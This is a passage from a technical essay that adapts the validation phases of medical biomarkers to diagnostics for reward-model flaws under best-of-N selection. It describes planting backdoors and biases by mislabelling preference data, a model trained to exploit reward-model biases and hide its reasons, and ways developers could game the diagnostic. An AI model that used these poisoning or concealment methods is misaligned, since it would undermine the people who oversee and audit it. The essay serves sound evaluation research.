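Pepe, Etzioni and colleagues (2001), in *Phases of Biomarker Development for Early Detection of Cancer*, proposed an order for the studies. They had cancer screening in mind, where the goal is to find tumours early enough to treat:

| Phase | What researchers do | What the study must show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Exploratory | Compare tumour tissue with other tissue | Some measurement differs, and which leads are most promising |
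| 2. Clinical assay | Test blood or another easily obtained sample from people with and without diagnosed cancer | The test separates the two groups well enough |
| 3. Retrospective | Test stored samples that people gave before their diagnosis | The marker changes well before symptoms appear, and which values should count as positive |
| 4. Prospective screening | Screen people in the target population | How many cancers the test finds, and how many people it refers for no reason |
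| 5. Cancer control | Study the effects of screening | Screening reduces deaths from cancer |

*Translation of proteomic biomarkers into FDA approved cancer diagnostics* reports that the US National Cancer Institute's Early Detection Research Network adopted the scheme. Reviewers have also used it to grade tests. For example, *Cell-Free DNA Methylation as Blood-Based Biomarkers for Pancreatic Adenocarcinoma* assigns studies of blood tests for pancreatic cancer to the five phases.

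The two main results of Phase 2 are the true-positive rate, or sensitivity, which is the share of people with cancer who test positive, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of people without cancer who test positive. Specificity is 1 minus the false-positive rate. Pepe and colleagues want researchers to set the minimum acceptable sensitivity and specificity before they look at the data. For screening, they give very high priority to keeping the false-positive rate low, because most people tested are healthy and even a small rate sends many of them for unnecessary procedures.

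Researchers set the screening cutoff only in phase 3. The patients in phase 2 have established cancer, so a cutoff that suits them may be too high for people whose cancer is just beginning. Phase 3 requires stored samples from volunteers who were healthy when they gave them, and records of who later fell ill, so researchers must find an existing collection or spend years building one.

A biomarker with a strong early-phase result still needs later-phase studies. *Early-Phase Studies of Biomarkers*, by Bossuyt, Feng and colleagues, shows how to calculate the sensitivity and specificity a test would need for its benefits to outweigh its harms. Even for biomarkers that reach these targets, the paper recommends studying what happens to patients when doctors act on the results.

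### Easy cases make a test look good

Carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA) is a protein that doctors can measure in the blood. In *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature*, Jaeschke, Guyatt and Sackett describe how researchers measured CEA in 36 people with known advanced cancer of the colon or rectum and found raised levels in 35. Levels were much lower in healthy people and in patients with various other conditions. CEA therefore looked promising for diagnosis, and perhaps for screening.

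Later studies included people with less advanced cancer and people with other cancers or digestive disorders. Accuracy fell so far that doctors abandoned CEA for diagnosis and screening. They kept using it to monitor patients already known to have colorectal cancer, which is a different context of use.

Researchers call this problem spectrum bias because the early study covered too narrow a spectrum of patients. To see how large the effect can be, suppose a hypothetical marker has a standard deviation of 1 in every group, with a mean of 0 in healthy people, 1 in people with other bowel disorders, 1.5 in early cancer and 4 in advanced cancer. The cutoff is 2.

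| Comparison | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced cancer against healthy people | 98% | 98% |
| Early cancer against other bowel disorders | 31% | 84% |

The assay and the cutoff are the same in both rows. Only the people differ.

Studies that recruit sick and healthy people separately are prone to this bias. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a textbook chapter, explains that such studies don't start with people whose condition is unknown, so they tend to enroll clear-cut cases in both groups. In *Pivotal evaluation of the accuracy of a biomarker*, Bossuyt, Feng and colleagues (2008) recommend choosing patients and controls at random from a single group of people, and measuring the biomarker without knowing which people are patients and which are controls.

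It would be easy to repeat the CEA mistake with reward models. A statistic that separates NaiveVerbosityModel, the deliberately crude scoring rule in the tests by Gui and colleagues, from a leading reward model has passed only an easy test, like CEA's test on the 36 advanced cancers. The hard cases are models such as Eurus, which had a negative tail excess on only one of five tasks. Good controls would include reward models that rank answers poorly but cause no loss, such as Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B on the GPQA science questions.

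Bias can also arise from who gets the definitive test. Jaeschke and colleagues discuss a study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The reference standard, the best available evidence of whether a patient had a clot, was angiography, an invasive X-ray of the blood vessels. Doctors were reluctant to order it for patients whose scans looked reassuring. The researchers therefore followed 150 patients who had reassuring scans but no usable angiogram. They gave these patients no treatment for a year, and none developed an evident clot.

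If a scan counts as positive when it indicates a high or intermediate probability of a clot, specificity is 52% among patients with usable angiograms and 63% when the other 150 patients are included.

The equivalent mistake for a reward-model diagnostic would be to measure V(N) only for the models it flags. Suppose 10 of a company's 100 reward models have a loss, and the diagnostic flags six of those 10 plus nine others. A team that measures V(N) only for the 15 flagged models finds six losses and nine false alarms. It never learns about the other four losses, so it can't tell whether the diagnostic's sensitivity is 60% or 100%.

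In the same lung-scan data, 88% of patients with a high-probability scan had a clot, compared with 33% of those with an intermediate scan, 13% with a low-probability scan and 4% with a nearly normal scan. A single cutoff that classed the top two groups as "positive" would hide the difference between 88% and 33%. The FDA accepts that a range of thresholds is sometimes more informative than a specific cutoff.

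### Patterns in the noise

In 2002, Emanuel Petricoin, Lance Liotta and colleagues published a blood test for ovarian cancer, which doctors usually find too late. They used a mass spectrometer, which sorts proteins by mass and charge, on samples from 100 women with ovarian cancer and 116 without. A computer program searched the readings from 50 women in each group for a pattern that told the groups apart, and the researchers then tested the pattern on the 116 samples they had not used to find it.

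The company Correlogic began turning the idea into a commercial test, OvaCheck, and two large laboratory companies planned to offer it in 2004. By then, the outside statisticians Keith Baggerly, Jeff Morris and Kevin Coombes had examined the researchers' public data. They concluded that the patterns came from sample processing rather than the biology of cancer. They found signs that nobody had calibrated the instrument against an external standard and that the procedure had changed partway through. Most tellingly, they could separate the cancer samples from the controls using parts of the readings that contained only noise. A second outside group also found that noise could be used to classify the samples.

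This account comes from the Institute of Medicine, which notes that Petricoin, Liotta and some of their coauthors dispute the criticisms. In July 2004 the FDA told Correlogic that its test, OvaCheck, was subject to the agency's rules for medical devices. The company disagreed, but the test never reached the public.

Holding back test samples didn't help because the training and test halves came from the same experiment. If technicians handle cancer samples and controls differently, the difference appears in both. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, warn that randomly splitting a dataset for an AI system can fail in the same way. The Institute of Medicine would have preferred test samples from another institution, collected at a different time and processed separately.

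An activation statistic could easily pick up artefacts of this sort. For example, if all the reward models with a known loss are older and run on an earlier version of a software library than the others, small numerical differences between the versions could separate the two groups perfectly. Training can also leave artefacts in models with planted flaws. One check modelled on Baggerly's would be to compute the statistic on input that can't reveal the flaw, such as random strings of characters. If it still separates the groups, something other than the flaw is probably responsible.

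### Fix the test, then look at the outcomes

The Institute of Medicine wrote its report after a failure at Duke University, where researchers had begun using gene-expression tests in clinical trials to predict which chemotherapy would help each cancer patient. In July 2010, more than 30 statisticians and bioinformatics scientists wrote to the director of the National Cancer Institute with concerns about the tests. The National Cancer Institute then asked the Institute of Medicine to recommend how to develop such tests properly.

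Under the report's central recommendation, developers write down the whole calculation, from raw data to prediction, and stop changing it before they apply it to samples that played no part in its development. The report calls fixing the calculation in this way "locking down" the test. Where possible, developers see the patients' outcomes only after applying the test. The complete test must pass analytical and clinical validation and be in its final form before a clinical trial in which its result affects treatment. The report calls this point the "bright line", and any later change sends the test back to the validation phase.

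The rule guards against overfitting. A test that draws on thousands of measurements from a few patients can fit chance patterns in that sample and then fail on everyone else. This problem is extreme for reward models. Suppose a developer describes each of 13 reward models with 4,096 activation values. Unless some of the models are nearly identical, some weighted sum of those values will perfectly separate the models with a loss from those without, even if the developer assigned the labels by tossing a coin.

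MammaPrint's history gives a rough idea of how much reusing development samples can inflate a working test's results. Its second study covered 295 patients, but 61 of them had also supplied samples for developing the test. The hazard ratio, which compares the rate of distant metastases in the poor-prognosis group with the rate in the good-prognosis group, was 5.1 (95% interval 2.9 to 9.0). A third study, of 307 new patients from five European centres, found that MammaPrint still predicted metastases, but with a lower hazard ratio of 2.32 (1.35 to 4.00). According to the third study, the reused samples may have inflated the earlier figure, although the third study's longer follow-up could also explain part of the gap.

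Locking a reward-model diagnostic would mean keeping the probe texts, layer, chat template, software version and cutoff unchanged. A user who replaces the default probes with better ones has probably improved the test, but the old error rates no longer apply. The cutoff needs particular care because choosing the value that looks best in the data adds its own bias.

Two reporting checklists let readers check whether researchers kept to this order. Under STARD, which covers studies of diagnostic accuracy, researchers should state the cutoff, whether they chose it in advance, and what happened to every participant. Under REMARK, which covers prognostic studies of tumour markers, they should describe the assay and how they arrived at any cutoff.

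### The stages applied to reward models

Mukundan and colleagues apply the general principle to AI systems that make claims about people, such as hiring tools, and argue that an institution should rely on an output only for the claim and use that its evidence supports. The medical documents don't cover reward models, so most of the following table is extrapolation. Only the first row has direct support from AI research, which comes from Reblitz-Richardson and Mahale's advice on interpretability tools.

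| Medical stage | Equivalent for a diagnostic statistic |
|---|---|
| Analytical validation | The value barely changes with new probe texts or another reasonable analysis, and it is high for positive controls |
| Phase 1 | The value differs between reward models with a measured best-of-N loss and those without |
| Phase 2 | True- and false-positive rates are acceptable on a varied set of reward models, including mediocre ones |
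| Phase 3 | A value from a small budget or an old policy predicts a loss at a larger budget or with a new policy, and the developer fixes the cutoff |
| Phase 4 | The developer computes the value for every new reward model and measures V(N) for all of them, flagged or not |
| Phase 5 and clinical utility | Acting on the verdict leads to better selected responses |

The phase 3 row fits least well. In medicine, the volunteer who gives the blood sample already has cancer or soon will, but nobody can see it yet. The closest parallel for a reward model is a loss that appears only at a budget nobody has tested.

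The default cutoffs in reward-lens haven't reached phase 1, and several of the statistics behind them would have trouble passing analytical validation. Reward Auditor is stronger analytically but hasn't reached phase 1 either. Tail excess and rank accuracy have progressed furthest, since the tests by Gui and colleagues resemble a small phase 2 study. Those tests measured the statistic and the loss on the same policies at the same budget, so neither tail excess nor rank accuracy has reached phase 3.

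The requirement in the last row can go unmet even when the others are met. For example, a developer might use N = 32 by default and drop to N = 4 for any reward model above the cutoff. In this example, two of 30 reward models do 6 points worse at N = 32 than at N = 4. The diagnostic flags both, along with four of the other 28, a false-positive rate of 14%. If those four would have gained 3 points each from the larger budget, the developer gains 12 points on the first two models and loses 12 on the other four, so using the diagnostic has no net benefit even though it is fairly accurate.

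### Where reward models differ from patients

Human biology changes slowly, so a cutoff for a blood test can stay useful for decades. But new base models and training methods appear within months, and a cutoff validated on last year's reward models may not suit this year's. Medicine's procedures would be far too slow to keep up. *Modernizing the FDA Biomarker Qualification Program*, a white paper from the advocacy group Friends of Cancer Research, finds that relatively few biomarkers have achieved FDA qualification in more than a decade.

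Provisional approval, which medicine also uses, might suit reward models better. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group distinguishes validated surrogate endpoints, which have strong evidence that they predict a specific benefit, from "reasonably likely" ones, which have a good rationale but not enough clinical data. The FDA can approve a drug for a serious disease based on a "reasonably likely" endpoint, and has required later trials to confirm the benefit. A team could similarly start using a cutoff on limited evidence, provided it keeps measuring V(N) on new reward models and withdraws the cutoff if the error rates get worse.

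Developers also have a large advantage over doctors, because they can measure the outcome quickly and repeat the experiment. A patient can't both have chemotherapy and go without it, so to test whether MammaPrint helps doctors choose, the MINDACT trial enrolled more than 6,600 women and randomly assigned treatment when MammaPrint and the usual clinical criteria disagreed. But a developer can run the same reward model on the same prompts at N = 4 and N = 32 and compare the results. If a program can check the answers, phases 2 to 5 might take weeks instead of decades.

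A biomarker is also less useful when the outcome itself is easy to measure. AlloMap is attractive because the alternative is a heart biopsy. A diagnostic statistic lacks that advantage on programming tasks, where outcomes are easy to check. When labels are hard to obtain, as with medical advice, the statistic is also hard to validate. Setting the cutoff on programming and mathematics and then applying it to medical advice would avoid that work, but it would change the context of use. In tests by Gui and colleagues, changing the task alone made a large difference.

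Even outcomes that are easy to obtain can be wrong. The FDA points out that blood creatinine, the standard marker of kidney damage from drugs, is neither highly sensitive nor highly specific, which makes it hard to judge any new marker against it. Similarly, a program can pass every test in a benchmark and still contain a bug, so a diagnostic that correctly flagged a reward model's preference for such programs would appear to be raising false alarms.

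The most serious difference from medicine is that developers can select or train reward models to pass the test, whereas a tumour doesn't change in response to a blood test. A team under pressure to ship may try 20 versions of a reward model and release the one with the lowest value of T. This is best-of-20 selection, with T as the proxy score. Whether it also selects for low true loss depends on how that loss varies among models with the lowest values of T, and a validation study on ordinary models would include few of those. Adding T to the training objective would optimise T more strongly, just as reinforcement learning can optimise a proxy further than best-of-N. A developer could lower T this way without reducing the true loss at all.

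Keeping some probes secret from the team that trains the reward model would help only until the team has seen enough verdicts to work out what the probes reward. A more robust safeguard is to measure V(N) directly in a few randomly chosen models that pass. These checks would also uncover losses that the diagnostic misses and show when the cutoff is out of date.

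## Can models with planted flaws calibrate the cutoff?

Calibrating a cutoff requires a varied set of reward models with measured best-of-N losses. Ordinary reward models provide few examples of a loss. Gui and colleagues found one in only nine of their 130 tests. A developer can get more examples by training reward models to have known flaws. Researchers call these models model organisms. Nobody seems to have used them to calibrate a best-of-N cutoff yet, but several studies have tried parts of the method on other problems.

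### Planting the flaws

To calibrate a statistic T computed from a reward model's activations, a team should plant several kinds of flaw, because T may respond to one and miss another. One flawed model could give higher scores for a surface feature, such as docstrings in programs. Another could score answers without regard to whether they fit the question. A third could rank most responses well but rank the best ones in reverse order.

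The easiest way to plant a bonus is to write code that adds points to the score whenever a response has the feature. This is enough to test a tool that uses only scores, but it can't test T, because it leaves the activations unchanged. For T, the flaw has to be in the weights. The team could take training pairs in which one program has a docstring and mark that program as better, whether or not it works. Doing this to 2%, 5%, 15% and 40% of the training pairs would give four strengths of the same flaw.

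*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that mislabels preference data to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour. Mislabelling about 5% of the data was enough to carry the backdoor through the reward model and into language models of up to 13 billion parameters.

Each flawed model needs a clean control with the same base model, number of training pairs and random seed, but with the original labels. T might respond to noisy labels of any kind, so the team should also train models with the same share of labels altered at random. Otherwise T could be like the ovarian cancer test, which seems to have picked up differences in sample handling.

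### Why the label has to be a measured loss

A planted flaw need not be exploitable. Take the earlier reward model with Q(u) = u, for which best-of-N returns a correct answer N/(N + 1) of the time. Now plant a bonus so large that any response with a certain feature outscores every response without it, and suppose that the feature has nothing to do with correctness. If the policy produces the feature with probability p, then

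$$V(N) = (1-p)^N \frac{N}{N+1} + 1 - \frac{1-(1-p)^{N+1}}{(N+1)\,p}$$

The first term covers draws in which no response has the feature. The rest covers draws in which k responses have it, so that the winner is the best of those k and is correct k/(k + 1) of the time. Here is the accuracy of the selected answer for three policies:

| N | Feature in 0.01% of responses | Feature in 1% | Feature in 50% |
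|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 80.0% | 78.8% | 66.3% |
| 16 | 94.0% | 87.8% | 88.2% |
| 64 | 98.2% | 78.0% | 96.9% |
| 256 | 98.4% | 71.6% | 99.2% |

The reward model is the same in all three columns, but only the middle policy loses much accuracy. At 1%, a draw of 100 responses contains about one with the feature, and the reward model selects it whatever its quality, so the selected answer is often no better than a random one. At 50%, many responses have the feature, and the reward model can still pick a good one among them. At 0.01%, a draw rarely contains the feature. In the middle column, accuracy recovers to 90% by N = 1,024, because a draw then contains about ten responses with the feature.

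In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) found what may be a natural case of the left-hand column. Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often scores a response higher when it has three spaces between words instead of one. This is clearly a bias, but few policies write that way. Wang et al. warn that a policy trained against a biased reward model may never learn the behaviour the bias rewards.

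The team should therefore run best-of-N with every model, flawed or clean, and label each combination of reward model and policy by its measured V(N). It should fix the largest budget and the smallest loss that counts before it looks at the results. Some flawed models will have no loss, and some clean controls probably will have one. Reese and colleagues report that ordinary training can leave AI models with "natural trojans", which are shortcuts, such as always associating cows with grass, that an attacker may be able to exploit like a planted trigger. If the team labelled all its clean controls "not exploitable", it would count correct warnings about controls with such shortcuts as false alarms.

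Some measurements will be too noisy to classify a model. If the 95% interval for a model's loss includes both zero and the smallest loss that counts, the team should put that model in a separate "undetermined" group.

### Choosing the cutoff and testing it blind

The team then chooses the cutoff using some of the flaw families and their controls, freezes the whole calculation, and applies it to the other families. Splitting the models at random would be a much weaker test, because models with the docstring bonus would end up in both halves. Ideally, the test models should also have a different base model. Whoever computes T should receive the models under random names and learn the outcomes only after recording the verdicts.

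The last step is to apply the unchanged cutoff to ordinary reward models, measuring losses in the same way. This step matters most because the cutoff is meant for these models. The team should report error rates separately for each family and strength, which also shows how small a loss the diagnostic can detect. The number of models needed depends on how low an error rate the team wants to demonstrate.

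### Tests that counted only the hits

Of the studies closest to this protocol, only the one by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy tested a reward model. Their tool gives a language model scored responses and prompts it to identify features that the high-scoring ones share. It then tests each proposed feature on pairs of responses that differ mainly in that feature, and prompts the language model for variations on the most promising features.

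To see what the first stage misses, the researchers injected three known biases, toward openings such as "Certainly", section headings and lists. Code added a fixed bonus to the score when a response had the feature, plus random noise to represent everything else that affects a score. The tool did best when many responses had the feature and many did not. It could still propose the right feature when the bonus was very small compared with the noise.

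That last result may be less impressive than it sounds, because a tool that proposes "opens with an affirmative" when the bonus barely affects the scores might also propose it when there is no bonus, and the experiment had no clean control to check this. Each data point also comes from only ten trials, so even ten successes would give a 95% interval of 72% to 100%. The later stages do remove many wrong proposals. Of the 17 candidate biases in Skywork-V2-8B that reached the final test, ten passed, meaning that the reward model significantly favoured the feature and a language-model judge significantly disfavoured it.

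In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues planted a flaw in a language model at Anthropic by training it to exploit the flaws of reward models. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 fictional biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases and to hide why it was doing so, and it also exploited the other five.

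Four teams investigated the model without knowing what the researchers had planted. The three teams with access to its training data found the hidden objective, the fastest in 90 minutes. The fourth team could only send the model messages and hadn't found the objective after more than 70 researcher-hours.

To pass this test, a team had to explain the cause of the behaviour and name over 90% of the biases, so a lucky guess wasn't enough. But all four teams examined the same flawed model, so the game can't measure how often a team would have found a harmful objective in a model that had none.

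In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B and tried some of the same techniques without running a new game. In the original study, asking the model to write the user's next message revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples, and asking it to describe the assistant in the third person did so in 11.4%. On the replica, both techniques failed almost completely.

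In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger version of the exercise, with 56 language models and 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or inventing citations. An AI agent examined each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. In each run it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The best tool raised the success rate from 35.5% to 58.0%.

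Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, and wrong guesses weren't penalised, so these results don't provide a false-alarm rate. False alarms still caused problems with one tool, which adds a vector to the model's activations to try to make it more honest. The altered models' outputs often contained false confessions of misbehaviour. The agent followed up these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

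### Tests with clean controls

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, came closest to the protocol, though their models predicted outcomes for stroke patients. They trained eight models on data from a large clinical trial and made three flawed copies of each. The first copy underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, the second reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and the third had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary value of a variable such as age. GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, audited each of the 32 models three times and could see only the predictions it asked for.

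The researchers committed to their judging rules before the first run, and a review at that stage found two problems that any team following the protocol might face. Error messages exposed the layer of code that added the flaw, so the auditor could have spotted a flawed model without studying its predictions. One of the risk factors chosen for reversal also had almost no effect in the clean model, so reversing it created almost no flaw to detect.

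The auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the effective sample size is 24 models, and the 95% interval is 80% to 99%. The one flaw it missed was the weakest of the reversals.

In 21 of the 24 runs on clean models, the auditor also listed at least one problem. It listed more problems on average for clean models (17.3) than for flawed ones (10.0), so using the number of reported problems as a diagnostic statistic would have ranked the two groups in the wrong order.

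Judging by the published figures, a better rule would be to call a model flawed only if the first problem on the list passes the researchers' check against the model itself. This would have flagged at least 68 of the 72 runs on flawed models (94%) and 6 of the 24 runs on clean ones (25%). The rule would need testing on new runs, since it was derived from these results. The six false alarms may also be real flaws that nobody planted, because a problem that passes the check is present in the model. Estimating the 25% rate still required clean models as controls.

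The task was easier than a real audit in one respect, because the auditor's instructions named the three kinds of flaw to look for. Liu and Yang wrote a short program to search for those three kinds, and it found all 24 flaws.

The largest tests with clean controls come from TrojAI, a research programme of the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA). Teams wrote detectors that examine a trained model and predict whether it contains a backdoor. The testers ran the detectors on secret sets of clean and altered models and published the scores. One set, from the *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* of the US standards agency NIST, contains 1,000 image classifiers. Other rounds covered text, reinforcement learning, cybersecurity and large language models, but not reward models.

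Reese and colleagues describe two main approaches in the programme's final report. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters. It was fast and worked best on small models when the detector had other models for comparison, but was much less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion searches for the input that sets off the backdoor. It takes far more computing but was arguably the most successful approach. Detectors that worked for one kind of AI often failed on another. NIST warns on its leaderboard that the scores only indicate performance on the specific dataset tested.

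The weight-analysis results are discouraging for a reward-model diagnostic that uses only weights, since many reward models are large. But the comparison with backdoors may be too pessimistic, because a bias towards confident wording affects the scores of ordinary responses, while a backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears.

| Study | Planted flaws | Clean controls? | Reward models? |
|---|---|---|---|
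| Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy | 3 biases, injected by code | No | Yes |
| Marks and colleagues | 1 language model | No | No |
| Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues | 1 language model | No | No |
| Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues | 56 language models | No | No |
| Liu and Yang | 24 clinical models | Yes, 8 | No |
| Reese and colleagues | Large sets of several kinds of model | Yes | No |

The two studies with clean controls didn't test reward models, and none of the six measured a loss under best-of-N.

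### The same flaw, planted differently

The two techniques failed on the replica, which suggests that a tool's success depends on how the model was built. AuditBench shows this more clearly because it plants each behaviour in four ways. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs with the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% with the hardest. Tools that use the model's activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models but lowered it by about 4 percentage points on the hardest. AuditBench warns that a benchmark with only one training recipe could create false confidence in a tool.

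Part of that gap might exist because some of the models showed their hidden behaviour more strongly. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They planted three harmless quirks in small language models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They produced 61 models using seven training methods, and adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often under every method. They then tried to read the quirks from the models' activations with four tools.

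The usual way to plant a quirk is to train a finished model further on examples of it. The researchers also tried a more realistic method they call integrated training. They mixed the examples into the data for one of the model's original training stages and reran that stage. For two of the four tools, the integrated models were among the hardest to read in nearly every comparison.

Distillation made the quirks even harder to find. The researchers trained a new model with a different base on the outputs of a model that already had the quirk. One tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the original models and 16.3% in the distilled ones.

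Other changes had less predictable effects. In eight comparisons with the activation oracle, mixing unrelated text into the training data made the quirk clearly harder to find in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four. The ranking of the training methods also varied with the quirk and the base model. A developer therefore can't simply measure how much easier planted flaws are to detect and then correct for the difference.

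A cutoff calibrated on planted flaws could miss most cases of the same flaw when it arises during ordinary training. Suppose T averages 0 in clean models and 3 in models with a flaw added after the main training, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A cutoff of 1.64 flags 91% of the flawed models and 5% of the clean ones. If the same flaw raises T by only 1 when it arises during ordinary training, the cutoff flags only 26% of the models that have it, even if the best-of-N loss is identical.

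The false-alarm rate stays at 5% in this example because it depends only on models without the flaw. This makes it the easier of the two error rates to apply to ordinary models, as long as the clean controls resemble those models.

### When planting damages the model

Planted flaws can also be unrealistically hard to find. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue that researchers usually check only whether the planted behaviour appears, and overlook damage to the rest of the model. They propose three criteria: the model should reliably show the behaviour, keep the base model's general abilities, and have outputs and activations on ordinary text that look like the base model's.

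Published models can fall well short of this. The researchers examined 80 models that another group had trained to follow a hidden rule when deciding, for example, whether to buy a car. On a standard test of conversation, the models averaged 86% of the base model's score. Their written reasoning scored only 47% for naturalness, where 100% means a judge can't tell it from the base model's. Planting the same rules with DPO recovered much of the loss.

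Wang, Bau and Wallace then looked at 19 of the models from the *Lottery* study. They used the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into words. The closer a model had stayed to its base model, the more of the quirk the tool recovered:

| What the model retained | Rank correlation with recovery by the logit lens |
|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU, a multiple-choice test) | +0.76 |
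| Conversation quality (MT-Bench) | +0.61 |
| Naturalness of written reasoning | +0.58 |

A tool that fails on a badly damaged model might therefore work on a healthy one. The evidence for this is fairly thin. Even if the 19 models were independent, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.58 would run from about 0.2 to 0.8, and the models have only three different quirks among them.

The relationship also changed direction in a larger set of 163 models with planted biases about patients' gender, age or race. A similar tool detected more of the race bias in models that kept more medical accuracy (+0.49), but less of the gender bias in models that kept better conversation skills (−0.40). All these results are correlations, so something else about the training could be responsible.

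Reward models would need their own version of the three criteria. The team could check that the planted feature earns extra points, that the flawed model ranks ordinary pairs about as accurately as its clean control, and that the two models give similar scores to ordinary responses. The second check is particularly important for calibration. If planting a docstring bonus also makes the model worse at judging programs in general, T may detect that general damage, and the team could mistake this for detecting the bonus.

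The checks can't all be absolute requirements, because some flaws necessarily make a reward model less accurate. For example, a model that ignores the question can't rank answers as well as its control. For such flaws, the team could add controls that are equally inaccurate for a different reason, such as random label errors.

### From planted behaviour to natural behaviour

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested activation-reading tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. They collected surprising responses from ordinary language models, then edited the prompts to find the causes. One model misread a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the two inputs a and b.

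The researchers then gave AI agents an original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could use one of three tools that read the model's activations. All three tools had helped in earlier audits of models with planted behaviour, but none improved the agents' predictions here. This held for two target models and for agents from three companies.

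The tools supplied information that sometimes helped. But their outputs tended to include both the prompt feature and the behaviour without connecting them. For one tool, the output contained an explicit statement that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

This is a reason for caution about transfer from planted to natural cases, though it doesn't isolate the effect of planting. In the earlier audits, agents had to discover a hidden behaviour, whereas here they could see the behaviour and had to predict the effect of an edit. This harder question may account for some or all of the difference. A study of reward models could avoid this problem by testing both planted and natural cases for a best-of-N loss.

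### More realistic flaws for reward models

Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models from many training recipes, including integrated and distilled ones, and matching how strongly the models show the behaviour. For reward models, this would mean matching the size of the best-of-N loss.

Integrated planting should be easier with reward models than with language models, where it requires repeating part of a long and expensive training process. A typical reward model learns to score in a single round of training, so a team can alter some of the preference pairs and rerun the whole round.

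Distillation is also simple. The team uses the flawed reward model to label the better response in many ordinary pairs, then trains a new model on those labels, much as Gao and colleagues trained small proxy models on labels from a larger one. The new model may pick up only part of the flaw, so the team would have to measure its loss again.

Wang, Bau and Wallace recommend DPO over training on example answers, and advise against mixing in general chat data without a specific reason. Neither recommendation transfers directly, because both concern models that write text. Their third recommendation, merging, could be more useful. It takes a weighted average of the flawed model's weights and the original model's:

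$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{flawed}}$$

In one of the medical models, the planted bias stayed about as strong when q was lowered from 1 to 0.8. At q = 0.6 and below, it was too weak to count. Moving from the flawed model towards the original also raised medical accuracy from 82% to 97% of the original's.

For a reward model, the clean control could take the place of the original. A team could then make several strengths of a flaw from one pair of trained models. It would still need to measure the loss at each value of q, since the medical example shows that the effect needn't shrink in proportion.

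These repairs make planted models look more like ordinary ones by a few chosen measures, but Wang, Bau and Wallace acknowledge that researchers could end up optimizing those measures without making the models more realistic. A safer approach is to check whether the cutoff also works across planting methods. The team could choose the cutoff using flaws that it added after the main training, then test it on integrated and distilled flaws. If the detection rate falls sharply, it would probably fall again on natural flaws.

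### Why plant flaws at all?

On tasks with automatic checks, a developer could skip planting flaws and calibrate the cutoff on ordinary reward models. That would remove the problem of transfer, and it is the right choice where enough natural losses exist. But few are known so far, and most come from one benchmark. The models that have them also differ from the others in age, base model and training data, and T could reflect any of these differences. A model with a planted flaw differs from its control only in what the team changed. The team can also vary the strength of a planted flaw, which it can't do with a natural one.

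Planted flaws are especially useful for showing that a diagnostic doesn't work. If they are generally easier to detect than natural flaws, the detection rate on planted flaws is an upper limit for the rate on natural ones. Suppose T flags 3 of 20 models with a planted flaw and a large measured loss. The 95% interval for its detection rate is 5% to 36%, so it would probably miss most natural cases too. This argument fails if planting has damaged the models in ways that hide the flaw, which is another reason to check their general abilities first.

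A success supports much less. If T flags 19 of the 20, it may have detected the flaw or only traces of how it was planted. The result justifies a test on ordinary reward models, but a developer shouldn't yet use the cutoff to clear or reject one.

Even a very small experiment could help evaluate the hacking-risk flag in reward-lens. A developer could train one reward model to prefer confident wording, confirm the preference on a few hundred pairs of responses, and compare the model's cosine for confidence with that of a clean control. If the two cosines barely differ, there is little point in looking for the right cutoff.

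## Where should the cutoff lie, and how many models does it take to justify it?

Suppose a statistic T tends to be higher in reward models that cause a loss under best-of-N. A developer still has to choose how high T must be to trigger an alarm, and then show that the alarms are reliable. The answers depend on how common the loss is among similar models and how harmful each kind of mistake is, neither of which the developer can learn from the reward model alone.

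Here, a model is "flawed" if its measured loss is at least the chosen size for a stated policy, task and range of N, and "sound" otherwise.

### The same test in two populations

As with medical tests, sensitivity is the share of flawed models that a test flags, and the false-alarm rate (1 minus specificity) is the share of sound models that it flags. A developer who has just seen an alarm needs a different number, the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flagged models that are flawed. It depends on the base rate π, the share of all models that are flawed:

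$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\pi \times \text{sensitivity}}{\pi \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\pi) \times \text{false-alarm rate}}$$

Take a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and apply it to 1,000 reward models:

| | Half are flawed | 6.9% are flawed |
|---|---|---|
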